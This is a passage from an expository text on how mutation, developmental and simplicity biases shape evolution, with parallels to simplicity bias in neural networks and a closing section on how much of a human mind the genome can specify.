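In all three species the estimate is close to 1 and clearly above 0. Most of these mutations spread only because they were useful, so selection still mattered, but mutation rates affected which of the useful mutations spread. Mutation rates predicted the details poorly in *M. tuberculosis*, where few mutations protect against any given drug and a single change in one gene accounts for 445 of the 4,413 cases.

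Some of the yeast and *E. coli* mutations were probably hitchhikers, which spread because they shared a genome with a useful mutation. Selection did not favour hitchhikers for their own effects, so they could make the influence of mutation rates look too strong. Cano and colleagues estimated that hitchhikers made up about 24 per cent of the yeast cases and 13 per cent of the *E. coli* cases. Those shares would have to reach about 65 and 44 per cent, respectively, for the influence of mutation rates to lose statistical significance. In their simulations, *β* fell towards 0 as populations produced more mutations, as the example of A and B would suggest.

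### Parallel adaptation in nature

Evidence from wild species is harder to interpret because nobody can rerun their evolution, but researchers can compare species that adapted independently to the same problem. *The role of mutation bias in adaptive molecular evolution* (Storz, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) compared 35 pairs of closely related birds, one living at high altitude and the other lower down, such as the bar-headed goose and the greylag goose. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and thin air favours versions that bind oxygen more tightly. For pairs in which the high-altitude bird had evolved such a version, Storz and colleagues recreated the haemoglobin of the pair's common ancestor and tested the mutations separately and in combination to find which caused the difference.

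Six of the ten different amino acid changes they identified were due to mutations at CpG sites. If CpG sites had no special role, each change would have about a one-in-ten chance of occurring at one. We would then expect about one such change, and six or more would occur by luck only about once in 7,000 tries. The sample is small, but the experiments established what each mutation does, which researchers studying wild species often have to infer.

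Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, looked for an excess of transitions in a wider range of cases, from insects that resist insecticides to mammals that echolocate. They counted only amino acid changes that had evolved more than once. In nature they found 132 transitions and 99 transversions, whereas without mutation bias one would expect one transition for every two transversions. In laboratory experiments the counts were 304 and 83. Measurements of fitness show hardly any difference between transitions and transversions among the fittest mutations, so it is unlikely that the excess arises because transitions do less damage to proteins and are therefore useful more often.

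### The dispute over Arabidopsis

In these examples, the mutation bias does not depend on which mutations would be useful. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) made a more surprising claim in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, that mutations are rarer where they would do more harm. In this small flowering plant, which geneticists often study, they reported lower mutation rates within genes than between them, and especially low rates in essential genes. They linked the difference to chemical marks, on DNA and on the proteins that package it, that may help protect or repair these regions.

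Selection is unlikely to produce such a pattern one gene at a time. Suppose a gene suffers a harmful mutation once in 100,000 copies, and a new mechanism halves that rate for this gene alone. The mechanism would spare one offspring in 200,000, an advantage too small to overcome drift unless the population were very large. A mechanism that recognises marks shared by many important genes would bring a larger benefit, so Monroe and colleagues at least propose the right kind of mechanism.

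The dispute is mainly about the data. Part of the evidence came from mutation accumulation lines, which researchers breed in a way that lets most new mutations persist, even harmful ones. According to *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, critics found that many of the supposed mutations were sequencing errors. Such errors are more common in the regions that seemed to mutate more, so they could create the pattern. Monroe and colleagues maintain that their result holds after they correct these errors.

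They also used genetic differences among natural populations as evidence. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, object that selection removes harmful mutations from genes after they arise. This can alter the balance of rare and common variants in genes even if genes mutate as often as the rest of the genome. The population data therefore do not establish that genes have a lower mutation rate, and the claim rests largely on the disputed mutation counts. Even if the claim is correct, the bias would make harmful mutations rarer without favouring the particular changes that a plant would need in a new environment.

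### Developmental constraint and lines of least resistance

Even if mutation rates were equal, some bodily forms would arise more often than others, because genes affect the body through development. In 1985 John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias toward producing some variant phenotypes rather than others, or a limit on how far phenotypes can vary, caused by how the developmental system is built and works. Many later biologists reserve "constraint" for the extreme case. *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, for example, uses "constraint" for forms that mutation cannot produce and "developmental bias" for differences in how likely forms are to arise.

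*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* reports an objection by the biologist Isaac Salazar-Ciudad to the word "bias". He argues that we imagine a range of possible forms and are then surprised that most of them never appear, when development is simply doing what it does. The reply is that the word has a clear meaning if mutation is the standard of comparison. Development is biased if equally likely mutations produce some forms more often than others, as they would if development favoured simple forms.

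A milder bias can show up as a genetic correlation between traits, as in the birds used to illustrate Lande's equation, whose beak length and depth each had a genetic variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8. Suppose selection favours an increase in both, with a slope of 0.1 on each. Both then grow by

1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 mm per generation.

Now let selection be just as strong but favour longer, shallower beaks. Length grows by

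1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.02 mm,

and depth shrinks by the same amount. The response is nine times slower because most of the available variation makes beaks larger or smaller overall, and little of it changes their proportions. A change that takes 10 generations in the easy direction takes 90 in the difficult one, if selection and the genetic variances stay the same. With a covariance of 1, length and depth could not change in opposite directions at all, which would be a constraint in the strict sense.

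In 1996 the biologist Dolph Schluter called the direction with the most genetic variation a genetic line of least resistance, and argued that related species tend to diverge along it. In the example, length and depth increase together along this line. The effect should fade with time if selection keeps favouring the same optimum, because even a slowly evolving population eventually reaches it. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* notes that Maynard Smith and colleagues themselves advised "extreme caution in claiming that such constraints are responsible for evolutionary trends".

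### Forty million years of fly wings

In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) tested how long such effects last. They recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet on each of more than 50,000 wings of fruit flies and their relatives, and reduced these to wing size and 20 measures of shape. They then compared the variation that new mutations create, measured in inbred laboratory flies; the genetic variation within a species, measured in a population from Florida; and the differences that have evolved over about 40 million years, measured across more than 100 species.

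The three patterns were very similar. The best estimate of mutational variation accounted for 92 per cent of the differences in how fast the various aspects of wing shape had evolved. The relationship was close to proportional, so an aspect of shape with twice the mutational variation had diverged about twice as fast. Another estimate, from flies with only one copy of each new mutation, accounted for 67 per cent.

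Wings evolved far more slowly than their variation allowed, so a shortage of variation in some directions does not by itself explain the match. New mutations create as much variation in 187 generations, or about 19 years for these flies, as separates species after a million years. In the laboratory, breeders can change wing shape substantially within tens of generations. Yet the wings have diverged at less than a ten-thousandth of the rate that drift alone would produce, so something must have slowed their divergence.

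One possible explanation is that most mutations that affect wings also do harm elsewhere in the body, leaving little usable variation. Houle and colleagues find this implausible, because the harmful mutations would need to affect the wing in nearly the same pattern as the usable ones. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to more than 900 kinds of flies and 185 million years, and again found that existing variation predicts divergence. They also looked for harmful side effects in 71 genetic lines of another fly, *Sepsis punctum*, and found little sign of them, though their test could have missed small effects.

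In *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, Cai (2026) proposes that selection acts mainly on wing size. In his simulations, shape changes only through chance and through mutations that also affect size. He gave each of 20 populations a different, slowly changing best size and followed them for 20,000 generations. The differences in shape that evolved matched the pattern of mutations, as in real flies. Strong selection on size also slowed the evolution of shape about 100-fold, because it removed many mutations that would have altered both.

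There is some support for this in real flies. Selection uses up genetic variation, so a trait under strong selection should have a low ratio of variation in the population to variation supplied by mutation. Wing size has the lowest ratio of the wing traits, at 72, compared with a median of 347 for shape. However, the model's 100-fold slowdown is well short of the more than 10,000-fold gap that Houle and colleagues found, so at these settings the model explains the match better than it explains the slow pace.

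### Whether past selection shaped the variation

Cai's model takes the pattern of mutations as given. But past selection could also have produced the match between mutation and evolution, by shaping development so that mutations now tend to produce the kinds of change that were useful before. This could happen, for example, through the links between genes that Watson and Szathmáry described. The apparent arrival bias in today's flies would then be partly a result of earlier selection.

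The bias in wings is old. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* measured how development makes wings vary in *Sepsis punctum*, whose ancestors separated from those of fruit flies about 64 million years ago. The pattern in this species accounted for 76 per cent of the differences in how much mutation varies each aspect of wing shape in fruit flies, and for 38 per cent of the differences in how fast those aspects had diverged. This could mean that wing development has hardly changed since the common ancestor, but it could also mean that selection has kept favouring the same combinations of traits.

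Houle and colleagues take the second possibility seriously but doubt it. In some models selection brings mutational variation into line with what is useful, but in others it does the reverse, depending on how genes interact. Cai offers a further test: if selection had long favoured the same combinations of traits that mutation produces, the genetic variation within a population should be about as concentrated in a few directions as the mutational variation. In fruit flies it is more evenly spread, which fits selection on size better. However, it is even more evenly spread than his model predicts, and he cautions that estimates of mutational variation are uncertain and that both kinds of selection may operate together.

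## The tendency towards simple and robust forms

Biologists have used small molecules to study which forms random genotypes tend to produce, because a computer can come much closer to listing every genotype and its resulting form for a small molecule than for a fly's wing. They found that simple forms are far more common than they would be if all forms were equally likely, and that simple forms also tend to withstand mutation better.

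### From genotypes to phenotypes

A genotype–phenotype map links each genotype to the phenotype that develops from it. The best-studied example is RNA folding. Some letters in a strand pair with others, and the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, is the phenotype. A strand of 55 letters has about 10³³ possible sequences but only about 10¹³ possible structures. That is an average of roughly 10²⁰ sequences per structure, but few structures are near the average. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the structures account for more than half of the sequences.

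For example, suppose a genome has 20 sites, each of which can be 0 or 1. Form A develops whenever 5 particular sites have the right values, whatever the other 15 are, while form B needs the right values at 12 sites.

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that must have the right value | 5 | 12 |
| Genotypes that produce the form | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 2⁸ = 256 |
| Single mutations that leave the form unchanged | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

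A has 128 times as many genotypes as B, so random mutation will usually produce A far more often. Even if B's advantage is ten times A's, A takes over about 13 times as often. Schaper and Louis called this form of arrival bias "the arrival of the frequent" in 2014. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, reports that populations in their simulations discovered frequent phenotypes orders of magnitude faster than rare ones. The number of genotypes only roughly predicts how often a phenotype will arise, though, because a population starts from particular genotypes, whose closest mutants may not be typical of the whole map.

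### The coding-theorem bound

The usual explanation for why forms with many genotypes tend to be simple comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines an object's descriptive complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with *M* keys has a 1 in *M*¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing the digits 0101… up to a length of 1,000. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the 21 characters of *print "01" 500 times;* produce the same result, and the chance of typing those is 1 in *M*²¹. A sequence with no pattern has no such short program. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, apply this reasoning to genes. If development follows the genome like a set of instructions, a form that needs few instructions,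 such as form A, leaves the rest of the genome free to vary.

Dingle and colleagues derived a bound for maps that are much less powerful than a general-purpose computer. Suppose the map itself is easy to describe. A short program can then run through all the inputs, record how often each output occurs and give every output a code name, with shorter names for more common outputs. An output that comes from one input in 1,024 gets a name about 10 bits long, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The program and the name together describe the output completely, so its complexity can't be much more than 10 bits. Common outputs must therefore be simple. In symbols,

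*P*(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*a* *K*(*x*) − *b*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that a random input produces the output *x*, *K*(*x*) is the estimated complexity of *x*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map. For 55-letter RNA, *a* is 0.32 and *b* is 3.2. A structure with a complexity of 50 can thus come from at most about one random sequence in 600,000, and a structure with a complexity of 100 from at most one in 40 billion.

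No general method can calculate the true complexity of every object, so Dingle and colleagues estimate it with the Lempel–Ziv compression method. They write the output as a string of 0s and 1s, divide it into pieces that each end where the string stops repeating earlier material, and multiply the number of pieces by the logarithm of the string's length. The string 0101010101010101 has three pieces, so its estimated complexity is 3 × log₂ 16 = 12. The less regular string 0001101001000101 has six, which gives 24.

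The bound sets only the maximum probability of an output, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far less probable than the bound allows come from unusually simple inputs, which are few. The bound also applies to individual outputs, not to groups of outputs. Each complex output may be very unlikely, but there are so many of them that a random input could still produce a complex output more often than a simple one.

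The map must also be simple compared with its outputs. Dingle and colleagues built a map from a 32 × 32 table of randomly chosen 1s and −1s. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because the details of the table determined which ones they were. Simplicity bias appeared when they filled the table by repeating one simple row, shifted by one place each time. RNA folding meets the condition because the same physical rules apply to strands of any length. It is less clear whether the rules for the development of whole animals are simple enough.

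### Symmetry in proteins, RNA and a gene network

Many proteins form complexes of several units, which are often symmetrical. Johnston and colleagues argue that symmetrical complexes arise more often, so selection for better function may not be the only reason they are common. They studied 34,287 complexes from a public database and measured the complexity of each arrangement by the number of different interfaces (surfaces where units bind) it requires. Among complexes of six units, the most common arrangements needed few interfaces, and symmetrical arrangements made up a much larger share than they do among all the arrangements six units could form.

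To separate arrival from selection, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together. Each genome specifies up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges bind to which. All shapes made of 16 tiles share the highest fitness, so selection cannot favour one of them over another. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but they made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

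Johnston and colleagues also generated 100 million random genomes without selection. The frequency of each 16-tile shape in this sample closely predicted how often it evolved. Simple shapes still predominated when the researchers changed the mutation rate or gave every shape a random fitness.

This evidence is strong for tiles but weaker for proteins. Real protein complexes also become rarer as they get more complicated, in much the same way, but Johnston and colleagues accept that the match is probably so close partly by chance. They consider arrival bias the main explanation for symmetry in proteins. However, real complexes differ in fitness, and the simulations do not measure how much symmetry itself helps a protein work.

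Researchers can compare natural RNA directly with random sequences. Strands of 30 letters have about 3 million possible secondary structures. A database of natural RNA contained 17,603 of them, which tended to be simple. The correlation between a structure's frequency in the database and its frequency among random sequences was 0.71. For strands of 100 letters, Johnston and colleagues grouped the structures into broad shapes and found a correlation of 0.92, though from only 932 natural sequences.

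Their third example was a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast, with 60 equations and 156 adjustable quantities. They gave these quantities random values 5 million times and recorded how the level of one protein complex rose and fell. Simple patterns were by far the most common, and the pattern in real yeast was the simplest and most common of all. But many of the other patterns might not allow a cell to divide, so selection could also have favoured the real one.

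Johnston and colleagues expect little simplicity bias in traits that depend on many genes and already vary widely within a population. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found the bias in biologist Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", figures that a computer program generates from a few numerical genes. The paper says that clear evidence from the development of real organisms will be harder to obtain.

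### Neutral networks

In the imaginary genome, form A was more common than form B and also more robust, because more of its mutations left the form unchanged. More common forms are usually more robust, since a form with many genotypes tends to have many that are one mutation apart. Arrival bias therefore favours robust forms as well as simple ones. Selection can add to this bias by favouring the more robust genotypes among those that produce the same form.

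*Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, by van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), explains how evolution favours robust forms. The genotypes that produce a given form make up a neutral network, in which two genotypes are linked if they differ by a single mutation. Mutations within the network do not affect fitness, while those that lead off it are harmful. Genotypes with many neighbours in the network therefore lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, and the population gathers around them.

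The smallest example has three genotypes in a row, X–Y–Z. X and Z each have one neutral neighbour and Y has two, so the average over the network is 4/3, or 1.33. At equilibrium, the population satisfies

*d* × (share of a genotype) = sum of the shares of its neutral neighbours,

where *d* is the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. The solution is 41.4 per cent at Y and 29.3 per cent at each of the others, which makes *d* equal to √2, or 1.41. The mutation rate does not appear in the equation, so in a large population the degree of robustness depends only on the shape of the network.

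Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 letters long, that fold into the same structure. Each sequence has 54 possible single-letter mutations, and on average 12.0 of them preserve the structure. The theory predicts an average of 15.7 for an evolving population, about 31 per cent more. Simulated populations approached this value whether they started with sequences of high or low robustness.

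The effect appears only if the population size multiplied by the mutation rate per genome is well above 1. If the product is far below 1, the whole population shares a single genotype at any one time and drifts over the network without favoring its well-connected parts. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applied the same theory to an enzyme in the laboratory and estimated that, once a large population had settled, about 51 per cent of single-letter mutations would leave the enzyme working, which is more than the average over the network.

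### Survival of the flattest

If mutations are frequent enough, robustness can outweigh faster reproduction. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives a simple model in which a strain's growth is its copying rate multiplied by the share of its offspring that are viable. Suppose strain A copies itself 10 per cent faster than strain B, but 40 per cent of A's mutations are lethal, compared with 20 per cent of B's.

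| Average mutations per offspring | Growth of A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On a fitness landscape, A is on a high but narrow peak and B is on a lower but broader one. A outcompetes B when mutations are rare, but loses to it once offspring have more than about 0.48 mutations on average.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested this with computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each of 40 ancestors founded two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the experimenters selected the 12 pairs in which the program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. In two of these pairs it was more than ten times as fast. They then let the two programs in each pair compete at a range of mutation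 rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won when the rate was high enough.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is a component of fitness, since it affects how many descendants survive. Copying rate alone is therefore an incomplete measure of fitness at high mutation rates. On this view, "survival of the flattest" is a case of natural selection, though the phrase may suggest an exception to it.

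Populations on broad peaks do not always win. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes simulated competitions in which populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in all cases but one. Wilke and Adami wrote in 2003 that virologists had not yet clearly demonstrated the advantage of broad peaks, though *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that researchers later extended the experiments to viruses that infect bacteria.

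The mutation rate limits the benefit of robustness to mutations. If one offspring in 1,000 carries a new mutation, complete robustness increases the number of viable offspring by at most about 0.1 per cent. That could matter in a large population, but it would not make up for noticeably slower reproduction. Many RNA viruses have about one mutation per genome per generation, so robustness could benefit them far more.

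### Flat minima in neural networks

A neural network's training may end in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the parameters greatly increase the error, or in a flat one, where they make little difference. Some researchers have linked flat minima to better performance on new data. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, points out that the large, connected regions of low error in neural networks resemble the neutral networks of genotypes.

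However, evolution and gradient descent would favor flat regions for different reasons. A population moves to flat regions because mutation harms fewer offspring there. Ordinary gradient descent trains a single network without offspring, so a preference for flat minima would need another cause, such as noise from the random batches of training examples. Evolution strategies are closer to biological evolution because they score many noisy copies of a network, which may be why they avoided meaningless short answers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. A flat minimum protects a network against changes to its parameters, but this does not by itself show that the network will handle new inputs better.

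Skriloff tested part of the analogy. In an earlier evolutionary model, how well populations coped with alternating environments depended partly on the number of genotypes that produce a form. Skriloff trained small networks alternately on two tasks, each requiring a yes-or-no answer to each of 128 inputs, and measured how close the networks came to mastering both. Over 9,720 training runs, how much the tasks disagreed explained 94 per cent of the variation in this measure, while the neural equivalent of the number of genotypes explained 0.01 per cent.

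Skriloff's proposed explanation is that a population explores many parts of a neutral network at once, whereas a single training run occupies one point. The experiment is evidence that similar-looking landscapes can have different effects on the processes that explore them, but it does not test the link between flatness and performance on new data.

### Selection for matching complexity

Selection can limit complexity even if every variant is available from the start. In Rappeport and Nitzan's model, each type is a rule that turns a cue, such as temperature, into a response, such as the thickness of a cell membrane. A type's fitness depends on how well it responds to cues. The complexity of a rule is its number of adjustable parameters, which is at most nine in the main simulations. The complexity of the environment is the number of parameters in the rule that gives the ideal responses.

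The population contains several classes of rules, each with 2,000 randomly chosen members of the same complexity. In every generation, all the rules receive the same random cue, random noise slightly shifts the best response, and the replicator equation updates each rule's share of the population. There is no mutation and no fitness penalty for complexity.

In any one generation, the fittest rule usually came from the most complex class. Yet the class that eventually took over was usually the one that matched the complexity of the environment. To explain the difference, Rappeport and Nitzan write the growth of a class as

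growth of class = fitness of its best member × Occam factor.

The Occam factor, a concept from Bayesian learning, is the best member's share of its class before selection divided by its share afterwards. It is low if the current best member has been rare and is now spreading quickly through its class. For example:

| | Complex class | Matching class |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of this generation's best member | 1.0 | 0.8 |
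| Its share of the class before selection | 1% | 60% |
| Its share of the class afterwards | 2.5% | 68.6% |
| Occam factor | 0.4 | 0.875 |
| Growth of the class | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A complex class nearly always has some rule that happens to suit the current cue and noise, but it is a different rule each time. Each new best rule did badly in earlier generations, so it is still rare and adds little to the growth of its class. In the matching class, the same rule keeps doing well and becomes common. In classes that are too simple, the best rules also stay the same, but none of them fits the environment closely.

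The simplest classes of rules lead at first because a random simple rule is less wrong on average than a random complex one. But selection improves the complex classes faster because fitness varies more within them, so the class that matches the ideal rule eventually overtakes the simpler ones. If the ideal rule then changes, the simple classes lead again. When Rappeport and Nitzan changed it every 50 generations, the complex classes never had time to catch up, and the population remained simpler than its environment.

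Linear rules and polynomials gave much the same results. When the rules were small neural networks, their complexity rose with the environment's but did not match it exactly. The model leaves out frequency-dependent selection, so it cannot represent arms races, in which rival species might drive each other towards more complex responses.

### Arguments for rising complexity

Some lineages have become far more complex since the first cells. Complexity may have increased partly because it was useful, but it can also increase without being useful. In 2010 the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed that diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or a constraint prevents it. They called this the zero-force evolutionary law. They define complexity as the number of different kinds of parts in an organism, or how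 much the parts differ.

Suppose an animal has two identical body segments, and random heritable changes alter the length of each independently, typically by 0.1 mm per generation. After 100 generations, the segments will typically differ in length by about 0.1 × √200 = 1.4 mm. The difference need not be useful to arise, because there are many ways for the segments to differ and only one way for them to be identical.

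Constructive neutral evolution can also produce complexity that brings no advantage. Suppose protein P works alone, but another protein, Q, happens to bind to it, with no useful effect. Then P acquires a mutation that would disable it if Q didn't hold it in shape. The mutation is harmless while Q is present, so it can spread by chance. Now the cell needs both proteins to do what one did before. Further mutations may deepen P's dependence, and undoing them all is less likely than adding another. Biologists have offered this kind of explanation for part of a molecular pump in fungi, which needs three kinds of protein where its ancestor needed two.

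These arguments can be reconciled with simplicity bias because the zero-force law assumes that parts vary independently. If both segments depend on the same genetic instructions, a mutation tends to change them together, and they stay alike. The tile simulations produced so much symmetry because a genome could use one kind of tile repeatedly. Whether random change makes a body simpler or more complex therefore depends partly on how many of its parts share instructions.

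Simplicity bias makes any particular complex form unlikely, but there are many more complex forms than simple ones. A lineage that starts out very simple may well become more complex, so long as many complex forms are available, even if the one it reaches was improbable. Constructive neutral evolution describes small steps from an existing organism, and these may lead to forms unlike those that a random sample of genotypes would produce.

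### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Like a genome, a neural network has a map, from its parameters to the function it computes. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured which functions random parameters produce in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The networks were biased towards simple functions before any training. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, in line with the bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived.

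Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple.

To find out whether simplicity bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in one network by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. In the network with the stronger bias, a function's probability roughly halved with every extra bit, so random parameters produced simple and complex functions about equally often. In the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but complex functions were so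 numerous that the network mostly produced those. It also made many more errors than the other network when the correct function was simple. Both networks did badly when the correct function was very complex.

This experiment is more informative than a correlation between simplicity and success, but a wider range of initial parameters may affect training in other ways. The networks and tasks were also tiny compared with those of modern language models. Like any inductive bias, a preference for simple functions helps only if it suits the data, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that philosophers dispute why we should expect it to.

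Training can add to the bias. *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests that training may favour solutions that use fewer parameters because they leave more parameters free for other purposes. The early lead of simple classes also has a parallel in training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks learn roughly linear functions before more complex ones.

The amount of training data also affects how simple a rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks come to use features of the data much as an ideal compression program would. Such a program minimises the combined length of a rule and the information the rule fails to predict. If a more complex rule takes 100 extra bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, it shortens the total only if there are more than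 1,000 examples. With little data, a network may therefore rely on a simple but misleading pattern, such as snow in photographs of huskies. More data can correct this, but can also lead the network to learn complex patterns that are unreliable.

### Different kinds of simplicity

Even if evolution and neural networks both favour simple solutions, they may not favour the same ones. A standard network passes each input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. It can't use a solution with a short description if that solution takes too many steps. The millionth digit of π, for example, has a very short description but takes many steps to calculate. Current networks therefore favour shallow computations. Language models can partly get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and continuing from them, but each word they write still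 comes from a fixed number of layers.

Evolution has no such fixed limit. An embryo develops through many rounds of gene activity, each building on the last, and a brain can work on a problem for hours. Slow development and long thought have disadvantages, but selection can still favour them if the results are good enough. A genome can therefore specify an elaborate body or behaviour with compact instructions that take a long time to carry out. Johnston and colleagues mention a measure of this, logical depth, which is the time needed to compute an object from its shortest description. They leave open how it affects simplicity bias.

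Another difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe an object. Switching from one general programming language to another provably changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits. This number is negligible for very long descriptions, but for short ones it may be large enough to reverse which of two objects is simpler. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on tests with real maps to show that their bound is still useful.

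Predicting which solutions a process will favour requires knowing what its own parts make easy to express, which may differ from what is easy to express in a general programming language. Parity rules take one line of computer code, yet they cannot evolve in Valiant's model. A genome can specify a left and a right hand with largely the same instructions, so two matching hands are simpler for it than two different ones. Some image-recognition networks apply the same detector at every position in a picture, so a pattern that may appear anywhere is simple for them. A network without this feature has to learn the pattern separately at each position. Similarly, a goal that is simple for a genome to build into a brain may be complicated for a neural network to learn.

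## What the genome specifies in a human mind

Natural selection can influence what an animal does without specifying each action. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how this influence became less direct as animals grew more complicated. Simple organisms inherited behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later animals inherited drives, such as hunger and lust, and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. A person who gets cheese from the fridge inherited hunger but learned this way of satisfying it. It is less clear whether selection shaped human values, such as caring about honesty or one's family, directly or whether people learn them under the influence of inherited drives.

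### Adaptations and fitness

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) stresses that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its design. The trait must have spread partly because it worked better than the alternatives, so it isn't enough that individuals with the trait left more offspring. If a landslide happens to kill most of the short people in a valley, tallness becomes more common there without being an adaptation. It also doesn't matter how many children people with the trait have today.

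The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides base their account of human behaviour on this distinction. In *The psychological foundations of culture* (1992), they argue that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. They give the example of a woman who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks people maximise fitness would ask how the salt helps her reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask which inherited mechanism makes people like salt, and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch in which humans evolved.

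Tooby and Cosmides (2015) explain that selection acts on the links between information and behaviour. Running helps an animal survive if it runs away from a lion, but not if it runs towards one. Brain circuits create these links. Mutations alter the circuits, and the circuits that best served reproduction in the past became common. Selection does not adjust what a living person does in a new situation. This helps explain why many men pay for sex that they hope will produce no children, while sperm banks have to pay their donors.

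Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, restated the idea for a wider audience. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and essential. Taste buds still work the same way now that chocolate is cheap and plentiful. He compares an adaptation to a screwdriver, whose purpose exists only in its designer's mind. A screwdriver made for one kind of screw does not change shape when someone uses it on another.

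Some critics reply that the distinction confuses how with why. A chess computer only executes instructions, they say, but that is how it maximises its chances of winning. However, the chess computer Deep Blue scored possible positions and chose moves that led to high scores. People also pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting a baby, but there is no sign that their brains calculate a similar score for fitness. One could still describe all behaviour as an attempt to maximise fitness that sometimes fails in unfamiliar surroundings, but that description would predict very little because it would fit a celibate monk as well as a mother of ten.

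### The genomic bottleneck

How much of a mind could a genome specify? The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or letters of DNA. At 2 bits per letter, it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares this capacity with the wiring of the brain. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with more than 1,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons communicate. To pick out one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

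10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it contained nothing else. Zador calls the mismatch a genomic bottleneck.

Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing those synapses would take about 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Its wiring is also largely the same from one individual to the next. A bigger genome would not be enough for mammals. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, but even a genome that size would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections in a human brain.

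The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) similarly contrasts orderly rules of development with a look-up table. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because compact rules are more likely to be general.

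Even a small genome can specify a lot of innate behaviour. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the burrow of its own. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate in this way. But a compact rule can also describe a learning process. His example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction is short, but the long search it requires produces a complicated network. The bottleneck rules out a genome that lists the brain's connections, but it allows both compact instincts and compact procedures for learning.

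### A model of the bottleneck

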